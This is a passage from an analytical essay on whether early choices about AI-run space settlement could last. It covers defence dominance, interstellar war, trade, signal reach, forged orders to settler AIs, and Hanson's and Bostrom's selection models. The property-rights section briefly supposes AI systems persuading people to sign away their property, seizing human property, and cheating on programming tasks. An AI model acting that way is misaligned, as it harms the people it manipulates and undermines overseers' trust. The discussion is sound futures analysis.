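Forethought takes most seriously the objection that followers can copy what the leader had to invent, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. If American AI systems taught German workers to build advanced robots in German factories, many of the new machines would be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop American companies from making very profitable sales. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that AI would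 make secrets easier to keep, because no human engineer would need to know them and a spy could not join a company staffed by software. In that case, even a small country with a lead of months or years might outgrow everyone if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

A temporary technological lead could give a country a permanent advantage in space, even if no country's share of territory exceeds its share of world output. Suppose a country produces 90% of world output because it got the new technology first. Other countries catch up once there is little left to invent, but if the leader has claimed 90% of the solar system by then, it keeps that territory. This lasting gain from using a resource before rivals do is called a first-mover advantage. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse compare it to Russia's expansion. Russia increased its territory about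 fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly thanks to better weapons, and that land still makes it powerful after several political upheavals.

### Keeping others on the ground

A leader might also try to stop everyone else from reaching space. One way would be to fill the space around Earth with debris and set off a Kessler cascade, in which each collision creates fragments that cause further collisions. According to Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial*, even a fairly severe accidental cascade would add very little to the cost of rockets passing through on their way to outer space. A deliberate attempt might make launches more expensive and close some routes for a while, but it would probably not stop departures.

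*Could space debris block access to outer space* points out that an attacker would have to launch the debris before anyone intervened, and that rockets could carry shields, which would be heavy but affordable. If a rocket would hit five dangerous fragments on average, and the collisions are independent, its chance of getting through is e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. A shield that made four in five of the fragments harmless would raise that chance to e⁻¹, or 37%.

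Militaries might find better methods than debris. A country with industry in space would already have a military advantage, because any challenger would first have to escape Earth's gravity.

### The first to launch may not arrive first

Whoever launches first can still lose a star to a faster probe. If the first probe travels at speed v₁ and a rival launches T years later at a higher speed v₂, both as shares of the speed of light, the first probe wins only at stars closer than

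T/(1/v₁ − 1/v₂) light-years

A probe travelling at half the speed of light and launched ten years before a rival travelling at 99% would arrive first only at stars within about 10 light-years. With the same lead, a probe at 99% would beat one at 99.9% out to about 1,100 light-years, but the far side of the Milky Way is some 75,000 light-years away. A rule that gives each star system to whoever reaches it first would therefore reward the fastest probes as much as the earliest launch. The advantage of launching first is secure only once nobody can build a noticeably faster probe.

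### What defence dominance means

In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis wrote about why states that want only to be safe still end up threatening each other. He said defence has the advantage when territory is easier to protect and hold than to take. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann later measured the balance between offence and defence as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the defender's forces. When this ratio is high, conditions are defence dominant.

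MacAskill builds on this work in his Forethought essay on persistent path dependence. If defence dominates, even a weak owner can keep its star systems, so the first allocation lasts without a central government to protect it. Castles and trenches favoured defenders on Earth only until attackers found a way past them. Defenders' advantage in space would have to survive every new weapon until technological maturity.

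Even if attacking takes many more resources than defending, a large enough rival could still defeat a star system's owner. The proponent of the three-stage model guesses that, between two stars with Dyson swarms, the attacker must use five times as many resources as the defender, and perhaps 20 times. At five to one, a single system could hold out against another of equal strength but not against an alliance of ten.

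Such a conquest could yield more energy than it consumed. If the defender used its star's whole output for defence for a century, the attack would take 500 years of a star's output. The captured star would replace that energy within 500 years and might shine for billions more. So the large amount of energy needed for an attack may not alone prevent war between stars, unless attacks usually fail or other powers punish the attacker.

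The balance between offence and defence can also vary from place to place. *Offensive Dominance in Space* (2024) applies the same theory to present-day military space policy and argues that the attacker has the advantage. Satellites follow predictable paths, and a ground-based weapon can reach them within minutes. Townsend (2020) examines how hard it is for states to distinguish offensive space systems from defensive ones. Lasers built to send power between stars would raise the same problem, since their owner could also use them to attack a neighbour.

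### War between galaxies

MacAskill and Moorhouse say that star systems appear to be defence dominant, but that they know of no standard analysis of the question. They argue that distance makes attacks take more resources and leaves neighbours with less to fight about, and that a defender could surround its system with dust. A collision with a one-milligram grain at 99% of the speed of light releases as much energy as 130 tonnes of TNT. One such grain for every square metre of a sphere as wide as Earth's orbit would take about as much material as an asteroid 60 kilometres across, which is little for a civilisation that can build a swarm. Dust would be much less effective against an attacker that approached slowly.

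The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025), who is not a physicist, gives a more detailed analysis of a war between two galaxies 2.5 million light-years apart. Each side controls its whole galaxy and has all the technology that known physics allows. Millidge considers three kinds of weapon.

Lasers give no warning, because the first light to arrive is the attack itself. Swarms across a galaxy might focus 10³⁵ watts on a target a few hundred kilometres wide, enough to blow Earth apart in about two thousandths of a second (Millidge gives a shorter time). But an attacker 2.5 million light-years away sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes just as long to get there. It can still hit stars and planets, because their movements are predictable, but it would almost certainly miss a habitat that changed course at random.

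Projectiles travelling close to the speed of light can steer towards a moving target, but the defender may see them coming. At 90% of the speed of light, a projectile arrives up to 280,000 years after the light from its launch. The defender can make it miss without destroying it, by blinding its sensors and pushing it slightly off course. A laser can do this with far less energy than the attacker used for the launch.

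Invasion ships have to brake, and their exhaust would be visible for thousands of years. As in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, the braking fuel would also leave little room for anything else. On arrival, the invaders would face an enemy whose whole industry was already in the system.

Millidge concludes that a prepared defender would win. It would take its stars apart and spread the hydrogen among billions of moving habitats. The podcaster Rob Wiblin, who draws on this analysis, adds that the defender would also hide weapons for retaliation and constantly search for enemy replicators. He concludes that whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it, so a settlement phase of a few million years could determine who owns what from then on. An attacker who hated the defender might still fight, even if it would lose more than it gained.

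### War between neighbouring stars

Stars in the same galaxy are usually much closer together than galaxies are, which weakens several of these advantages. A projectile launched from 10 light-years away at 90% of the speed of light gives about 13 months' warning instead of 280,000 years, and at 99% it gives 37 days.

Habitats would still be able to dodge a laser. If the attacker is 10 light-years away, its information is 20 years old when the beam arrives. In that time, a habitat accelerating at a ten-millionth of Earth's gravity can end up farther from its expected position than Earth is from the Sun.

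A Dyson swarm cannot dodge this way, because it has to stay around its star. Suppose an attacker puts the whole output of an equally bright star into a beam as wide as the swarm. The beam covers a disc of area πr², while the defender's own starlight spreads over a sphere of area 4πr². A collector facing the beam therefore receives five times its usual light, four parts from the beam and one from its own star. Temperature rises with the fourth root of the energy absorbed, so a collector that normally runs at 230 °C would reach about 475 °C, which could ruin its electronics. Ten such beams would heat it to nearly 1,000 °C, well above the melting point of aluminium. This simple estimate leaves out mirrors and other defences, but it shows how an alliance might overwhelm a single system.

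Capturing a star system is harder than devastating it. An attacker 100 light-years away would wait two centuries between firing and seeing the damage, and the defender may have rebuilt by then. Survivors in ships far from the star could also return before any invaders arrived.

The first division of star systems would be least secure at the start, when settlements are new and easiest to attack. The first probe to reach a star may have only a few years before a rival's arrives, and by the three-stage model's estimate, even a basic swarm would take about 20 years to build. If a rival arrived before then, two small industries would fight at close range, where striking first might decide the outcome. The settlers would need at least another century before they could start taking the star apart and spreading out, as Millidge recommends.

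Over very long periods, even a strong defence may not be enough. If a system faced one serious attack every million years, it would have at least an even chance of lasting a billion years only if each attack had no more than about a 1 in 1,400 chance of succeeding. Physical defences also do nothing against a message that manipulates the settlers, which takes very few resources to send. The case for defence is good for mature civilisations of similar size, but much weaker for a young colony or one with far larger neighbours.

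### Trade after the first allocation

Owners who cannot conquer each other's star systems can still trade them. MacAskill argues that the final allocation would depend very heavily on the first, even if trade eventually moved every system to whoever could make the best use of it, because people can only trade what they own.

Suppose there are 50 bright and 50 dim star systems. Ada owns 45 of each and Ben owns five of each. Ada values a bright system at 2 and a dim one at 1, and Ben has the opposite tastes. If Ben swaps his five bright systems for five of Ada's dim ones, the value of her holdings rises from 135 to 140 and the value of his from 15 to 20, but Ada still has 90 systems and Ben still has 10. No further exchange could make one of them better off without making the other worse off, which economists call an efficient outcome.

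Even if Ben were the better negotiator, Ada would not give up more than 10 dim systems for his five bright ones, so he could end up with at most 15. If they had swapped starting holdings, trade would have been just as efficient, and Ben would have ended up with about 90. Trade can change which systems each party holds, but it can make a poor party rich only if that party has something valuable to sell.

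Ben might have other things to sell, such as inventions, but at technological maturity everyone would have the same technology, and land and energy would make up more of each owner's wealth. Ben could also save more than Ada, but if neither can create new stars, he can gain them only as fast as she is willing to sell.

Trade could still make the future much better if the owners care about different things. Someone who wants to prevent suffering everywhere might pay others to ban cruelty in their systems, and those others might give up little by agreeing. But the influence of each moral view would depend on how much its supporters could offer.

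Gifts could change the allocation more than trade could. But a generous first owner might give away most of its systems and a dictator none, so the outcome would still depend on who took the systems first. It would also depend on the method of allocation, whether lottery, auction or shares released in stages.

These exchanges would be easiest before launch, when the parties can sell claims to stars that nobody has reached. After launch, a sale changes who controls a system only if the settlers there accept the new owner.

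### Whether property rights would survive superintelligence

Some AI researchers and commentators expect shares in AI companies to be worth whole galaxies one day. Critics object that this assumes today's economy will continue on a larger scale. Property rights depend on someone with the power to enforce them, and superintelligence would be more powerful than any existing state. The Spanish, who had better weapons, took the Aztecs' gold. An executive whose AI obeyed only him would have no reason to step down just because the board had a legal right to remove him. Even an AI that formally respected contracts could probably persuade people to sign their property away.

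An AI that cared about everyone might not preserve present holdings either. It would have no obvious reason to divide the universe according to who happened to own shares when the AI appeared.

One reply is that existing institutions might keep control throughout the transition. If AI systems continue to follow published rules and the law, anyone trying to change those rules secretly would need help from many colleagues. The officials and executives supervising the systems would mostly be wealthy people with an interest in keeping property rights. Critics answer that a company as a whole could rewrite the rules in its own favour, and that models that cheat on programming tasks do not reliably follow the rules they already have.

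Another reply is that the people who control a superintelligence might invent a form of property for themselves. If they disagreed about what to do with the universe, they could divide it into regions and build later AI systems to enforce the borders. They might size the regions according to company shares, though a group powerful enough to do this would have little reason to include outside shareholders.

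Supporters of property rights also point to animals, many of which respect each other's territory without courts. The biologist John Maynard Smith explained this with a game. Suppose a territory is worth 10 points and losing a fight takes away 30 points. If both sides fight with an even chance of winning, each gets (10 − 30)/2 = −10 on average. Suppose instead that everyone follows the rule that owners fight and newcomers withdraw. Each player is the owner half the time and gets 5 on average. A player who always fights would get 10 as owner and an average of −10 as newcomer, or 0 overall, so following the rule is better.

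If the loser of a fight loses only 5, a fight is worth 2.5 on average. The player who always fights then averages 6.25, and respect for ownership breaks down. The rule is therefore stable only when the loss from a defeat is greater than the value of the territory. This could hold between two superintelligences with equal defences, but an AI that was certain to beat humans would risk almost nothing by taking their property. Some supporters reply that AI systems might respect human property anyway, to avoid weakening the rule among themselves. But the AI systems could just as easily agree on a rule that left humans out.

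The critics' argument is strong against the claim that shares will one day buy a galaxy. It is much weaker against the second premise, which depends on possession rather than legal title. Even if today's shareholders lost everything, the first division of the stars could still last for billions of years, with an AI or a few officials as the owners. A title issued on Earth would count only if someone had built the settlers to honour it before the probes left.

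## When later instructions cannot reach the settlers

The third premise of the argument for lasting effects is that later corrections often cannot arrive, or that the settlers will not obey them. Whether a correction can arrive is a question of physics. It depends on how fast the settlers travel, how far they go and how long the senders take to notice a mistake. Suppose the senders find a mistake in a probe's instructions 100 years after it leaves the Sun. If the probe is travelling at 99% of the speed of light, a second craft is unlikely to catch it soon, but a radio or laser signal always travels faster than the probe.

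### How soon a signal overtakes a probe

After t years, a probe with speed v has covered a distance vt. A signal that leaves T years after the probe has covered c(t − T), where c is the speed of light. The two distances are equal when t = T/(1 − v/c), so the signal overtakes the probe at a distance of

d = vT/(1 − v/c)

This is the earlier formula for a race between two probes, with the second one moving at the speed of light. For a delay of 100 years it gives these results:

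| Probe's speed (share of light speed) | Distance at which the signal overtakes it | Years after launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 light-year | 101 |
| 50% | 100 light-years | 200 |
| 80% | 400 light-years | 500 |
| 99% | 9,900 light-years | 10,000 |
| 99.9% | 99,900 light-years | 100,000 |

At stars closer than this, the settlers arrive before the signal and follow their original instructions until it comes. A probe at 99% of light speed reaches a star 1,000 light-years away after about 1,010 years. A signal sent 100 years after launch arrives after 1,100 years, so the settlers follow the old instructions for about 90 years. This period is never longer than the senders' delay. At more distant stars the signal arrives first, so either the probe must be able to receive it in flight or the senders must keep repeating it. In the design MacAskill describes, the settlers build their radio telescopes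 only after they arrive.

Ninety years would be enough for the settlers to build a basic Dyson swarm and launch probes of their own. Those probes cannot stay ahead of the signal either, and each stop lets it catch up sooner. If settlers hop 10 light-years at a time at 99% of light speed and spend 20 years at each star, their frontier advances at only about a third of light speed. A correction sent a century after the first launch would then overtake the frontier about 50 light-years from the Sun, compared with 9,900 light-years if the probes never stopped.

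A correction sent within the Milky Way always arrives eventually, but it takes longer if the senders must wait for the settlers to report a problem. A report from a colony 100 light-years away and the reply together take 200 years, and an exchange with the far side of the galaxy takes about 150,000 years.

### The affectable universe

The expansion of space can prevent a signal sent from one group of galaxies from ever reaching another. Gravity holds the Milky Way and the 54 other galaxies of the Local Group together, so the distances among them do not grow with the expansion. Other groups are moving away from us at an accelerating rate. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculates how far anything sent from here could travel, assuming the standard model of cosmology, in which distances between groups will eventually double every 12 billion years.

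A simplified calculation shows why there is a limit. It measures light's progress by the present distances of the galaxies it passes. If distances doubled every 12 billion years from now on, light would pass galaxies out to about 8.7 billion light-years in the first 12 billion years. It would get only another 4.3 billion light-years in the next 12 billion years, because the gaps would be twice as wide, and only 2.2 billion in the 12 billion years after that. The total approaches a limit of 17.3 billion light-years. Space is currently expanding slightly faster than assumed here, and Ord's full calculation gives 16.5 billion.

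Ord calls the region within this distance the affectable universe. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those we can now observe. This is more than the 4.1 billion in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, partly because Ord uses a newer estimate of galaxy density. Light that leaves a year later will reach about one light-year less far, so about three galaxies pass permanently out of reach every year, or one part in 5 billion of the total.

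A probe that maintains 99% of light speed can get 99% as far as light can, or about 16.3 billion light-years. The catch-up formula still works between galaxies if we use present distances and a clock that slows as space expands. For delays that are short compared with the age of the universe, a message sent T years after launch can reach about 16.5 billion light-years minus T light-years. So a message can reach the farthest of these settlers only if it is sent within about 165 million years of launch. For settlers at 99.9% of light speed, the limit is 16.5 million years. A message sent a billion years after launch would miss about one in seven of the galaxies that the slower settlers eventually reach.

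Senders who had spotted a mistake would need much less time than this. But their messages would take a long time to arrive. By Ord's figures, light takes 30 billion years to reach half of the galaxies in the affectable universe and 100 billion years to reach 99% of them.

Ord estimates that the Local Group will lose contact with every other group in about 150 billion years. Earlier calculations that he cites give 100 billion and 175 billion years. He calls the time before this loss of contact the era of connection and the time after it the era of isolation. Neighbouring groups can exchange hundreds of questions and answers before the era of isolation begins. After that, wars and dangerous ideologies can no longer spread between groups, but groups also can't send each other corrections.

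### If dark energy is fading

Dark energy is the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion of the universe. For his figures, Ord assumes that its density stays constant, which means that w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, is −1. He also considers other values of w. If w stayed between −1 and −1/3, the results would be similar. If it stayed above −1/3, light could reach an unlimited number of galaxies. If it stayed below −1, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies and even atoms. When Ord wrote, measurements put w within about 10% of −1.

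The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, has since mapped millions of galaxies to measure how fast space expanded at different times. Its March 2025 results favoured dark energy that changes over time. According to Fermilab, the evidence ranged in strength from 2.8 to 4.2 sigma, depending on which other data the researchers included. Chance alone would produce a three-sigma result about 0.3% of the time, and physicists usually require five sigma to announce a discovery.

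The evidence since then has been mixed. *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026) reports that recalibrating the supernova data lowered the highest figure from 4.2 to 3.3 sigma but raised one of the lower figures from 2.8 to 3.2. A new measurement in *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026) reduced the preference for changing dark energy from 3.4 to 3.1 sigma with supernovae included, and from 3.2 to 2.7 without them. But Lea (2026) reports in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* that a catalogue of almost 3,000 supernovae has added to the evidence for change. DESI has finished its planned survey of 47 million galaxies and quasars, but the full dataset has yet to be analysed, according to UKRI's *DESI completes 3D map of the Universe and continues exploring*.

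If dark energy is weakening, the limits on contact could change completely. *Does Early Dark Energy Absorb the DESI Late-Time Dynamics Signal?* (2026) notes that the acceleration might eventually stop if the trend continues. Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025), in *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, tested one model of dark energy and found a 93.8% preference for a future change that may end in the collapse of the universe. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, calls such a collapse a remote possibility.

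These forecasts depend on extending a trend far beyond the data. Researchers usually fit the formula w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a), where a is the size of the universe relative to today. The DESI data favour a w₀ above −1 and a negative wₐ. With illustrative values of −0.8 and −0.7, w would rise past −1/3 once distances grew by two thirds. All the observations come from times when a was 1 or less, so they cannot show whether the formula holds later.

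The new measurements are therefore not yet a reason to replace Ord's figures, but they make it less certain that any settlers would be permanently out of reach. If the universe's expansion stopped accelerating permanently, messages might always be able to reach every group of galaxies. Messages between distant galaxies would still take billions of years, because they cannot travel faster than light.

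### Three regions of contact

Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculates how much conversation settlers could have with their home galaxy. He treats the greatest distance light can travel from now on, which he puts at 16.6 billion light-years, as a budget. While a probe travels to a galaxy at distance R, light could have gone R/v, with v as a share of light speed. Each message between the new colony and home then uses up another R. If the colony sends the first message, and n messages pass in total before the budget runs out, then

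R/v + nR = 16.6 billion light-years

Solving this for R gives the greatest distance at which n messages are possible. A colony can report home if n is at least 1 and get an answer if n is at least 2. If settlers spread at a constant speed for as long as they can, the formula also gives the share of colonies that can do each, because volume grows with the cube of distance.

| Speed of expansion (share of light speed) | Can report home and get an answer | Can report home but get no answer | Cannot report home |
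|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | 21% | 42% |
| 50% | 13% | 17% | 70% |
| 99% | 4% | 9% | 87% |

Faster settlement reaches more galaxies, but a smaller share of the colonies can send messages home. Most can receive messages from home but cannot reply. A message sent soon after launch can still reach them because it can overtake the settlers on the way.

*Two-way discussion* is possible within the Local Group for as long as anyone lives there, and for a limited time with settlers in the nearest few per cent of the galaxies that fast probes reach. Olson calculates that the Milky Way could exchange at most about 2,770 messages with NGC 300, the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group, and about 70 with the Perseus–Pisces supercluster. Settlers within our galaxy have far more time. A colony 100 light-years away could ask Earth five million questions in a billion years, waiting for each answer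 before asking the next.

This would allow a slow federation, with a common legislature or a court of appeal, but local authorities would have to handle anything urgent. *Stapledon's Interplanetary Man* (2012) argues that communities of neighbouring stars might be possible at light speed if their cultures lasted for hundreds of thousands or millions of years, but that larger ones are unlikely. A human ruler might not live to get an answer from a colony 50 light-years away, but an AI that does not age could wait for one.

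Enforcement is harder than discussion. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) notes that if an aggressor conquered a galaxy, its neighbours might need millions of years to find out and respond, and each would prefer that another did it. Contracts have the same weakness. In one example, Earl on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy each promise to run a computation that the other values. If Andy cheats, Earl finds out two million years later, having kept his own promise the whole time. Forethought concludes that any enforcer must already be present in every settled system.

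In the *receive-only* region, lawmakers at home can send laws but cannot learn how they work in practice. They would have to write rules general enough for places they will never hear from. If a rule turned out to be disastrous in one galaxy, they would not know to change it. They could only send improvements they had thought of at home.

Olson notes that a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet would gain nothing from colonies too distant to send anything back, so it should stop expanding at that distance. Expansion would continue if the senders valued distant lives for their own sake, or if each colony had its own reasons to settle the next galaxy. Because the second motive does not require anyone to keep the original goals, the most distant galaxies could fill up with settlers who no longer want what the first senders wanted.

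The region *beyond any later message* grows over time. For settlers at 99% of light speed, it is empty until 165 million years after launch. After 10 billion years it covers about four fifths of the galaxies they reach, and after about 150 billion years it covers everything outside the Local Group. Settlers there can have only the rules they brought, the messages that had already left home and whatever government they build themselves. They may still have neighbours in the same group of galaxies, so they are not necessarily isolated from everyone. *Avoiding Intellectual Stagnation* (2015) discusses whether isolated colonies founded as liberal democracies would remain so, and whether founders should try to prevent a slide into dictatorship or respect the colonies' independence. Founders could influence colonies in this region only through what they sent in advance.

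### Reach and authority

A message that arrives in time has no effect unless the settlers act on it. To do so, they need a working antenna, software that can decode the message, a way to tell who sent it, and a goal that gives them a reason to comply. The probe's designers decide all of this before launch, so the initial configuration includes both the settlers' goals and the means of correcting them.

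Suppose one probe goes to the nearest star, about four light-years away, with settlers whose only goal is to build as many solar panels as possible. Another goes 50,000 light-years, with settlers designed to obey an elected government on Earth. A message from Earth reaches the first group about 12,000 times faster, but only the second group will change its plans in response. The panel builders would treat an order to stop only as information about what people on Earth want, and might take it as a warning to prepare for an attack.

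Earth could try to enforce its instructions with weapons, but the attackers would take at least four years to arrive. If mature star systems are as easy to defend as Millidge and others think, an attack would work only while the colony was young. Earth could also offer to trade, if it had something the settlers wanted. Without force or trade, its authority over the settlers depends on their design and on whether that design has stayed intact.

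Distance can weaken authority even when the settlers want to obey. A government 50,000 light-years away would be responding to 50,000-year-old reports, and its orders would take another 50,000 years to arrive. An obedient settler would have to guess whether the government would still give the same order if it knew the current conditions. Designers could tell settlers to follow orders literally, which would sometimes be disastrous, or to use their judgement, which would give them room to disobey.

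### Forged orders and changed senders

If settlers obey messages, anyone who can imitate the authorised sender can control them. Error correction can repair accidental damage to a message but does not show who wrote it. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013), which examines conflict between civilisations, observes that across interstellar distances almost nothing except a physical visit can confirm whether a statement is true.

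Unlike strangers, settlers from Earth can carry something from home that helps them check messages. In a digital signature scheme, the sender keeps a secret key and the probe carries a matching public one. The probe can verify that whoever signed a message had the secret key, and that nobody has altered the message since. Most schemes rely on a mathematical problem that is hard to solve. If someone found a quick way to solve it thousands of years after launch, they could forge any order, including an order to adopt a new key.

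Other schemes are secure against any amount of computing power. In these, the sender and receiver share a long list of random secret keys and use each key for only one message. A forger who had to guess a 128-bit authentication code would succeed about once in 3 × 10³⁸ attempts. But the senders would have to guard these lists for as long as they wanted to send orders, and a thief who copied one could send orders with the same authority.

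Requiring several signatures makes theft harder. If an order needs five of nine keyholders, and each has an independent 10% chance of falling under an enemy's control, the enemy has about a 1 in 1,100 chance of getting five or more. But if each keyholder has an independent 50% chance of disappearing over the same period, there is a 50% chance that fewer than five will remain to sign. Forethought describes the same difficulty for its proposed nightwatchman, an AI on every probe that would enforce a few universal rules. It would accept changes to them only from "legitimate authorities". If the rules are too easy to change, rogue actors may rewrite them, and if they are too hard to change, mistakes become permanent.

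A signature cannot show that the sender still has the values that justified its authority. Suppose a dictator takes over Earth 5,000 years after launch, seizes the signing keys and orders every colony to build him an army. The signatures on his orders are genuine, so settlers who check only signatures will obey.

The designers could have the settlers compare each order with the founders' values, perhaps by asking a fresh copy of the original AI. The copy would probably reject the dictator's order. It might also reject an order to free digital minds, if the founders had regarded them as tools and people on Earth had since concluded that this was wrong, because both orders conflict with what the founders believed. To tell moral progress from a coup, the settlers would need to know how people on Earth had changed their minds. Telescopes might show whether Earth had built a new swarm but not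 whether its last election was fair, so nearly all the settlers' evidence would come from the senders.

Settlers who receive no instructions may also not know why. The senders may have died, lost interest or decided that nothing needs changing, or someone may be blocking the signal. If settlers do nothing without orders, the loss of Earth could paralyse every colony, but if they take silence as permission to govern themselves, anyone who can jam their receivers can free them from control. The designers have to choose a rule for silence too, and they cannot count on correcting it later.

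### Staying consistent without contact

Settlers beyond the reach of any message could still follow the same values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that each colony can stay true to the original values independently if its expedition has stable values. Two colonies that met after a billion years might have different habits and methods, but they would still share a procedure for settling those differences, because the founders wrote it before launch and each colony preserved it exactly.

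The procedure could include planned changes. For example, every colony might leave planets with native life alone for the first million years and then ask its stored copy of the original AI whether to continue. All the colonies would reconsider the rule without anyone having to send an order.

However, the same program gives the same answer only if it receives the same information. Suppose two colonies have to protect living things. One finds bacteria, and the other finds crystals that grow, copy themselves and slowly change. Each asks an identical stored judge what counts as life. By the time the colonies meet, each ruling may have shaped thousands of later decisions, and either would be hard to reverse. The colonies could use the shared procedure to choose which ruling to adopt, but they could not undo what they had already done.

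Nearby colonies could consult a central interpreter, so consistency without contact is mainly useful to settlers too far apart to share one. Following the same stored procedure could keep them from diverging simply because of distance. But if the founders made a mistake in the procedure, every colony that followed it faithfully would repeat the mistake, and the most distant ones could never receive a correction.

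## Whether different starting points would end in the same place

The fourth premise of the argument for lasting effects is that different starting points lead to different ends. This would be false if competition eliminated every kind of settler but one, or if settlers thought hard about their goals and all reached the same conclusions. In either case, colonies would end up alike and the founders' choices would matter little, even if settlers can keep their goals and hold their stars.

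### Five pictures of the future

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman set out five views of what will happen to intelligent life:

- Extinction: humanity will almost certainly die out within a million years.
- Evolution: life will spread through the stars and, under Darwinian pressure, quickly evolve to reproduce as much as possible.
- Moral convergence: reflection will reliably lead intelligent beings to one higher goal, such as making all creatures happy.
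- Permanent unpredictability: nobody will ever be able to predict what intelligent beings will choose to do over the next thousand years.
- Early contingency: a civilisation can stabilise many of its features for millions or trillions of years, but in many different forms, so its long-run behaviour depends on what happens early on.

If extinction, evolution or moral convergence determines the long-run future, the outcome will be the same whatever the founders do. If the future is permanently unpredictable, their choices might greatly change the outcome, but nobody could tell how, so the founders would have no reason to prefer one configuration to another.

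Extinction becomes less likely once settlement has begun, because no single disaster would reach every star and AI settlers could outlive humanity. Unpredictability would have to continue even after technological maturity, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think permanent unpredictability is unlikely. They argue only that early contingency is possible, and accept that there are reasonable arguments that extinction, evolution or moral convergence is probable. A civilisation able to fix almost any set of values might still end up devoted to reproduction because nobody organised to prevent it.

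### Hanson's race for empty stars

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, tried to predict how interstellar settlers would behave without knowing what they value. He reasoned that after a long enough race, the only settlers at the frontier would be those who had done whatever it took to stay there. His model makes five main assumptions:

- Settlers' values differ, or mutate, enough for some settlers to put speed first.
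- Each colony makes its own decisions.
- Nobody enforces claims to empty star systems, so each one goes to whoever lands first.
- Technology has stopped changing.
- Settlement has gone on long enough for the fastest settlers to pull ahead.

When a probe lands, its colony grows for a while and then turns its resources into new probes, most of which fail or hit dust on the way. The settlers choose how long to stay, how many probes to build, how tough to make them and how far to send them. Longer flights raise the average speed because they involve fewer stops, but fewer probes survive.

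Suppose a colony needs 20 years to prepare a launch, and its star system has enough usable material for 1,024 probes. The probes travel at 90% of the speed of light, and half of those still working fail in every 10 light-years of flight. If a flight is x light-years long, each generation takes 20 + x/0.9 years, and the average speed is x divided by that time.

| Settlers' choice | Probes launched | Length of flight | Expected survivors | Average speed (share of light speed) |
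|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use everything, short flights | 1,024 | 50 light-years | 32 | 66% |
| Use everything, long flights | 1,024 | 100 light-years | 1 | 76% |
| Keep half, long flights | 512 | 90 light-years | 1 | 75% |

The settlers who make short flights have 32 times as many daughter colonies, but they fall behind. As long as a colony at the frontier expects more than one successor, some settlers can give up extra successors in exchange for speed and pull ahead. The exchange stops when each colony expects exactly one. In Hanson's notation, the expected number of successors is

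G = R/(C × A)

where R is the colony's resources after it has built its launchers, C is the cost of a probe, and A is the number of probes that must leave for one to arrive. The frontier moves at the highest average speed for which G is at least 1.

Settlers who keep half their resources for other purposes lose less than 2% of their speed. But by the time the fastest settlers reach the far side of the Milky Way, 75,000 light-years away, the slower ones are 1,250 light-years behind and find the stars ahead of them already taken.

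The pressure to use all available resources also affects probe design. Hanson shows that if the chance of failure per light-year is constant, a trillion ordinary probes are worth no more than a million that can travel twice as far. In the example, it would be worth using up to 32 times the resources on a probe with half the failure rate.

Some settlers fall behind the frontier through bad luck. Hanson assumes they keep their ancestors' preferences, so they try to catch up instead of building a lasting civilisation where they are. They ignore anything that would take too long to turn into probes, which may include most starlight and interstellar gas. He compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. A region settled long ago could look almost empty, and Hanson suggests a wave of colonisation might already have passed our solar system without our noticing.

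If this model is right, the founders' goals would make little difference to most of the stars their descendants reach. But Hanson suggests that a slower wave with different preferences might follow and use what the first had left. A second wave from the same origin at 79% of the first's speed would cover about half as much space. The "trunks" could therefore go to settlers with quite different aims, and which settlers got them might depend on who set out.

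The model also leaves out coordination. Hanson argued in a 1998 email discussion of the paper that property rights would be hard to enforce at the frontier. If the rules slowed settlers down at all, anyone who broke them would get ahead, and the resources needed to catch a rule-breaker would grow roughly exponentially with the size of the lead. In another message, Hanson acknowledged that it was unclear how much such settlers would mutate.

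Ten years later, Hanson (2008) wrote in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the mix of "personalities" among our descendants in space will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. This makes early events important again, because founders could prevent the race by binding everyone to an agreement before the first launch. If they can't, they may start a race that eliminates most of their differences.

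### How competition could change minds

Selection could also favour some kinds of mind over others within a colony. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two ways a growing, technologically advanced society could lose everything we value. In one, people copied onto computers outsource more and more of their thinking to specialised programs, including arithmetic, language and eventually their personal decisions. Those who keep doing these things themselves are less efficient and lose out, until there may be no conscious beings left. In the other, minds remain conscious but do nothing except work, because time spent on love, games or music puts them at a disadvantage.

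Bostrom argues that past evolution gives us no reason to rule out either outcome, though he predicts neither. Humans came to enjoy friendship and art in conditions where these helped our ancestors reproduce, but the same activities might not help a digital mind that can copy itself in minutes.

He distinguishes two ways of losing such a competition. Minds that value other things besides work, which he calls eudaemonic, could die out. They could also survive, and even prosper, while their share of resources shrinks towards zero. Suppose they start with 99% of all wealth and their wealth grows by 1% a year, while minds that only work start with 1% and their wealth grows by 2% a year. The two groups are equally rich after about 466 years. After 1,000 years, the eudaemonic minds are about 21,000 times richer than at the start, but they own only about half a per cent of the total.

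Bostrom doubts that anyone could prevent the appearance of minds that do nothing but work. Error correction can stop random mutations, but minds also change as they learn, add abilities or combine parts of one another. Some people alive today would also happily give up leisure and make as many copies of themselves as they could. This last point is weaker for a colony descended from a single AGI, but the other sources of variation would remain.

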